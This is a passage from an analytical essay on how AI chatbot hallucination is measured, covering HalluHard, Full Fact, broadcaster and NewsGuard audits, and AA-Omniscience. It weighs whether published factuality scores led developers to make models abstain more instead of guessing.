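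Search helped more than the newer model did, mainly by reducing the number of invented sources. On research questions, search cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a bad reference from 28% to 6%, but the share that the cited source did not support fell only from 74% to 52%. Fan and colleagues found that the models could not open PDF files from the links they retrieved, so a model might cite the right paper and still make up what it contained. Claude Opus 4.5 did better, with 30% of its claims unsupported, probably because it cited encyclopaedias more often and research papers less. Some of its lead may reflect easier sources. Search made no useful difference to GPT-5.2 on legal questions or to Opus on programming.

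Outside programming, the models made more errors in later turns. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first reply reappeared later in the conversation, because the model's input for each new reply includes its earlier mistakes. A test that poses each question in a separate conversation can't detect this.

The researchers also asked several models 350 short questions, some about invented paintings and papers and some about real but obscure ones. The models usually declined to answer when the item was invented but often guessed when it was real. Tests that use only invented items, such as PHANTOMBENCH, may therefore make models look more careful than they are.

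Evidence that the judge is reliable is limited. Two postgraduates labelled just over 120 claims from ten research replies. The judge agreed with their consensus on 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, and they agreed with each other on 92.5%. All the models date from 2025, and Gemini models ran only without search because the judge could not open the links that Google's search service returned. The results show an improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 but don't show how today's models would do.

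### News and public information

SimpleQA and most similar tests contain questions whose answers will not change. People also ask chatbots about the news and current rules, where the correct answer can change from one month to the next.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tests this by putting the same questions to leading models every day. *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes the project, which rates answers for factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, including balance on democratic questions. The first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers ten weeks and 22 questions, from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Fact-checkers marked the answers by hand.

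Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive questions. But some chatbots presented outdated policies or figures as current, and several gave the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied throughout. In a few cases, a model's answer to the same question changed significantly, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

Ten weeks of daily questions could produce about 1,500 answers per chatbot, but they all concern the same 22 subjects, so the design is good for finding inconsistency but poor for estimating how often a chatbot is wrong in general. One report cannot show a trend, but Full Fact plans to publish further assessments over the next year, which could show one if it keeps the same questions and marking scheme.

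In the first five months of an earlier trial, Full Fact found 39 major errors, including chatbots accepting an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real. Some chatbots answered correctly days later because a correction had since been published, and they often cited Full Fact's own article on the claim. A rise in accuracy with search switched on may therefore reflect better information online rather than a better model.

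Broadcasters have run larger studies. In early 2025 the BBC had journalists review chatbots' answers to questions about the news, and they found significant issues in about half of them, according to Tech.co's *Study*. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a bigger study in October 2025, with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. Journalists reviewed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%.

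The 20% figure is the closest of these to a factual error rate, because the 45% also covers missing context and failures to separate opinion from fact. The second study added countries, languages and questions, so the fall from about half to 45% does not measure progress. The chatbots gave these answers in mid-2025, before GPT-5 came out. Broadcasters have a stake in the subject because AI companies use their journalism, although that does not make the journalists' judgements wrong.

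NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, runs the most frequently repeated audit. It tests ten leading chatbots on false claims circulating online, presenting each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of replies that repeated the false claim rose from 18% to 35%, while the share that gave no answer fell from 31% to zero.

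By subtraction, the share of replies that avoided the falsehood also rose, from 51% to 65%, because the chatbots had stopped declining to answer. Among the replies that gave an answer, the share containing the false claim rose from 26% to 35%. So about half of the 17-point rise in false replies came from answering more often, and the rest from giving the false claim more often when they answered. The claims change from one audit to the next, so harder claims may explain part of the rise. The sample is small, a third of the prompts imitate people who want false text, and NewsGuard sells data on false claims to AI companies. Even so, its figures are a reason not to assume that better recall and wider use of search made chatbots more reliable on contested news.

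Most of the tests that developers cite are in English. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* tested six commercial chatbots on stories from six BBC regional services and found weaker results in Hindi. Nine of the ten websites that the chatbots cited most were mainly in English, though only one of the six services publishes in English. A better score on AA-Omniscience, whose questions are all in English, may not mean more accurate answers for someone who asks in Hindi about local news.

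The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, reached a similar overall conclusion. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, the report found that models recalled facts better than a year earlier, but that leading models still gave confident wrong answers at significant rates. It also found that people tend to follow bad advice from automated systems because they miss the signs of error or trust the system's judgment over their own.

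### How publishing a score could improve a model

Published scores could make models more accurate in several ways. A company that ranks badly may want to catch up with its rivals. Buyers who can compare models may prefer one with fewer errors. Researchers inside a company can also use a public test as a target, since a problem is easier to work on when it can be measured. Jackson and colleagues released 600 of their questions for this last use, to help developers build factual and reliable models.

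Rankings give developers an incentive to lower hallucination rates. When AA-Omniscience joined Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in January 2026, the hallucination rate counted for 6.25% of the total. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was then about 91% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was about 49%, so abstaining more was worth about 2.6 points on the Index. Accuracy had the same weight, so Google would have needed to raise it by 42 percentage points to gain as much.

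The effect was similar for OpenAI in September. Artificial Analysis put GPT-6 Astra level with Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 points, 6 points above GPT-5.6 Sol. If the hallucination rate had stayed at 92% instead of falling to 51%, Astra would have scored 1.6 to 2.1 points lower, behind Fable 5.1. The range depends on whether the hallucination rate then counted for 4% of the overall score or 5%, as it does now.

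Bad scores also attract publicity. After Google released Gemini 3 Flash in December 2025, TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* told a general audience that the model often made up an answer when it didn't have one, citing its 91% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. Two months later, Google released a model with about half that rate. Similarly, the press reported o3's poor results on PersonQA in April 2025, and OpenAI presented much lower error rates with GPT-5 that August.

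Neither case shows that publicity caused the change. Customers and rivals can punish a high hallucination rate only if they care about it more than about other abilities, and these two models succeeded despite theirs. TechRadar's article also described Gemini 3 Flash as the most accurate and capable model in the tests, and a buyer might reasonably have chosen it for that. GPT-5.5 reached the top of Artificial Analysis's general ranking even though it guessed on most questions it couldn't answer.

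Meta's private testing on Chatbot Arena is the clearest evidence that developers respond to public rankings. Chatbot Arena ranks models by which answers people prefer, so this shows that companies will work for a high rank, but not that they will make their models more truthful to get one.

### Improvements that need no published scores

Larger models contain more factual knowledge, whether or not anyone publishes a factuality score. On HalluHard, the average hallucination rate fell from 85% for GPT-5-nano to 76% for GPT-5-mini and 72% for the full GPT-5. The rates for Anthropic's three Claude 4.5 models also fell with size, from 80% to 66% to 60%.

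Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied this problem across many safety tests in *Safetywashing*. They used a statistical method called principal component analysis to combine each model's scores on ordinary capability tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge, into one number for its general capability. They checked how closely that number correlated with scores on tests that researchers described as measuring safety. If the two rise together, a company can present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which the title calls "safetywashing".

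Scores on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, correlated at about 0.8 with general capability. A developer who trained a bigger model would therefore probably get a better score without working on truthfulness. The gain would still be real, since a model that knows more will mislead people less often. But a higher score is weak evidence that the developer made a special effort to improve truthfulness, and so weak evidence that published scores prompted one.

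The first AA-Omniscience results are a partial test of the same idea. Larger open models answered more questions correctly but did not always guess less. Jackson and colleagues give the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which had a better net score than versions of Kimi K2, a larger model, because its hallucination rate was only 51%, one of the lowest at the time. Knowledge thus rises with general capability, as TruthfulQA scores do, while how often a model guesses depends much more on how its developer trains it.

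Most of Anthropic's improvement on AA-Omniscience, and the first step of both Google's and OpenAI's, came from gains in knowledge, which would be expected from larger and better-trained models even without published scores. If publication had an effect of its own, it should be easiest to see in Google's and OpenAI's second steps, when their models began to abstain.

Reasoning and search also help explain the gains in accuracy. Turning on reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's average hallucination rate on HalluHard from 59% to 54%, although DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one. Search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate in half. Developers had strong reasons unrelated to hallucination scores to add both features, because reasoning made models much better at mathematics and programming, and search let them answer questions about recent events.

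Customers also want fewer errors whether or not anyone measures them. A law firm learns of the problem when one of its lawyers cites an invented case, even if it never sees a leaderboard. But commercial demand is hard to separate completely from published scores, because scores let buyers compare products before paying for one and so may strengthen a demand that already existed.

### Whether abstention changed after November 2025

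If AA-Omniscience changed how developers trained their models, hallucination rates on the test should have fallen faster after it appeared on 16 November 2025. The rates for the four largest American developers changed at different times, and not all in the same direction.

| Developer | Before or at publication | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, 88% | Gemini 3 Flash, 91%; Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 49% |
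| xAI | Grok 4, 64% | Grok 4.20, 22%, then 17% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, 81%; GPT-5.1, at most 64% | GPT-5.4, about 89%; GPT-5.5, about 86%; GPT-5.6 Sol, 92%; GPT-6 Astra, 51% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.1 Opus, 48% | Claude Fable 5, about 63%; Claude Fable 5.1, about 73% |

Google and xAI fit the theory best. Gemini 3 Pro came out the same week as the test, too soon for its developers to react, and Google's sharp change came in the next Pro model. xAI's rate had fallen by about two thirds by the time Artificial Analysis listed the Grok 4.20 models in spring 2026.

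OpenAI's releases don't fit well with the idea that the test's published scores led companies to reduce guessing. GPT-5.1, which guessed less than any other OpenAI model of the period until GPT-6 Astra, came out a week before the test. Its hallucination rate was no more than 64%, not the 81% The Decoder reported. No model in the first results had an accuracy above 39%, and GPT-5.1 had a net score above zero, so it gave fewer wrong answers than right ones. Per 100 questions, that means at most 39 wrong answers among at least 61 responses that weren't correct. OpenAI had therefore reduced guessing before anyone outside could rank its models on this test. After the test was published and included in a prominent index, the company released three models with rates between 86% and 92%. Those releases would have been unlikely if the leaderboard had created a strong incentive to guess less.

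Anthropic's models moved in the opposite direction from the one the rate rewards, but their net scores rose. Anthropic could have been trying to raise the net score, which it reports in its system cards and which a model maximises by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. The results would fit equally well if Anthropic had ignored the test and trained models that knew more.

These rates measure caution imperfectly, because each model's rate covers different questions and the settings and graders also differ. But these differences probably don't explain the drop from 92% to 51% between two successive OpenAI models in the same comparison.

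Developers were also teaching models to abstain before AA-Omniscience existed, as with Claude 2.1 in 2023 and GPT-5-thinking-mini in August 2025, so the test can't have caused either change. Earlier publications might have, because by August 2025 OpenAI had been publishing hallucination rates for some time and had just had bad press about o3. There is no recent period without published factuality scores to use as a baseline, since OpenAI already included them in its GPT-4 release in March 2023.

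Some developers clearly pay attention to the test. Anthropic and Liquid AI publish their own results on it, though OpenAI left it out of its launch table for GPT-6 Astra. Citing a score shows that a company finds it useful to publish, but not that the company trained a model to raise it. A company that omits its score may still have worked to raise it and left Artificial Analysis to announce the result in its public ranking.

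Results are more informative when developers could not have aimed at the test. Fan and colleagues published HalluHard in February 2026, two months after GPT-5.2 came out, so the test cannot have caused the 11-point improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2. GPT-6 Astra made far fewer mistakes than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's private set of user-flagged conversations, and its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was lower by almost half. Improvement on both suggests that OpenAI made the model more reliable in general instead of tuning it for the leaderboard, though OpenAI may still have done that work for publicity.

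A better test would compare a publicised set of questions with one that nobody outside the research team knew about. Suppose the average model's error rate on the questions it answered fell by 5 percentage points in the year before publication and by 15 in the year after, on the public set. If it fell by 5 and then by 12 on the secret set, only 3 points of the faster improvement would be specific to the published test. The other 7 would have to come from something that affected both sets, such as larger models, commercial demand or a general pressure to hallucinate less. But if publication itself made developers work on accuracy in general, both sets would improve equally and the comparison would miss that effect.

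Developers' own records would be better evidence than any such comparison. They would show whether a company added training on abstention after a poor ranking, how much of its budget it moved, and whether it had already planned the work. A tester could at least begin with open models. Their old versions remain available, so anyone could write new questions today and run them on every release since 2023.
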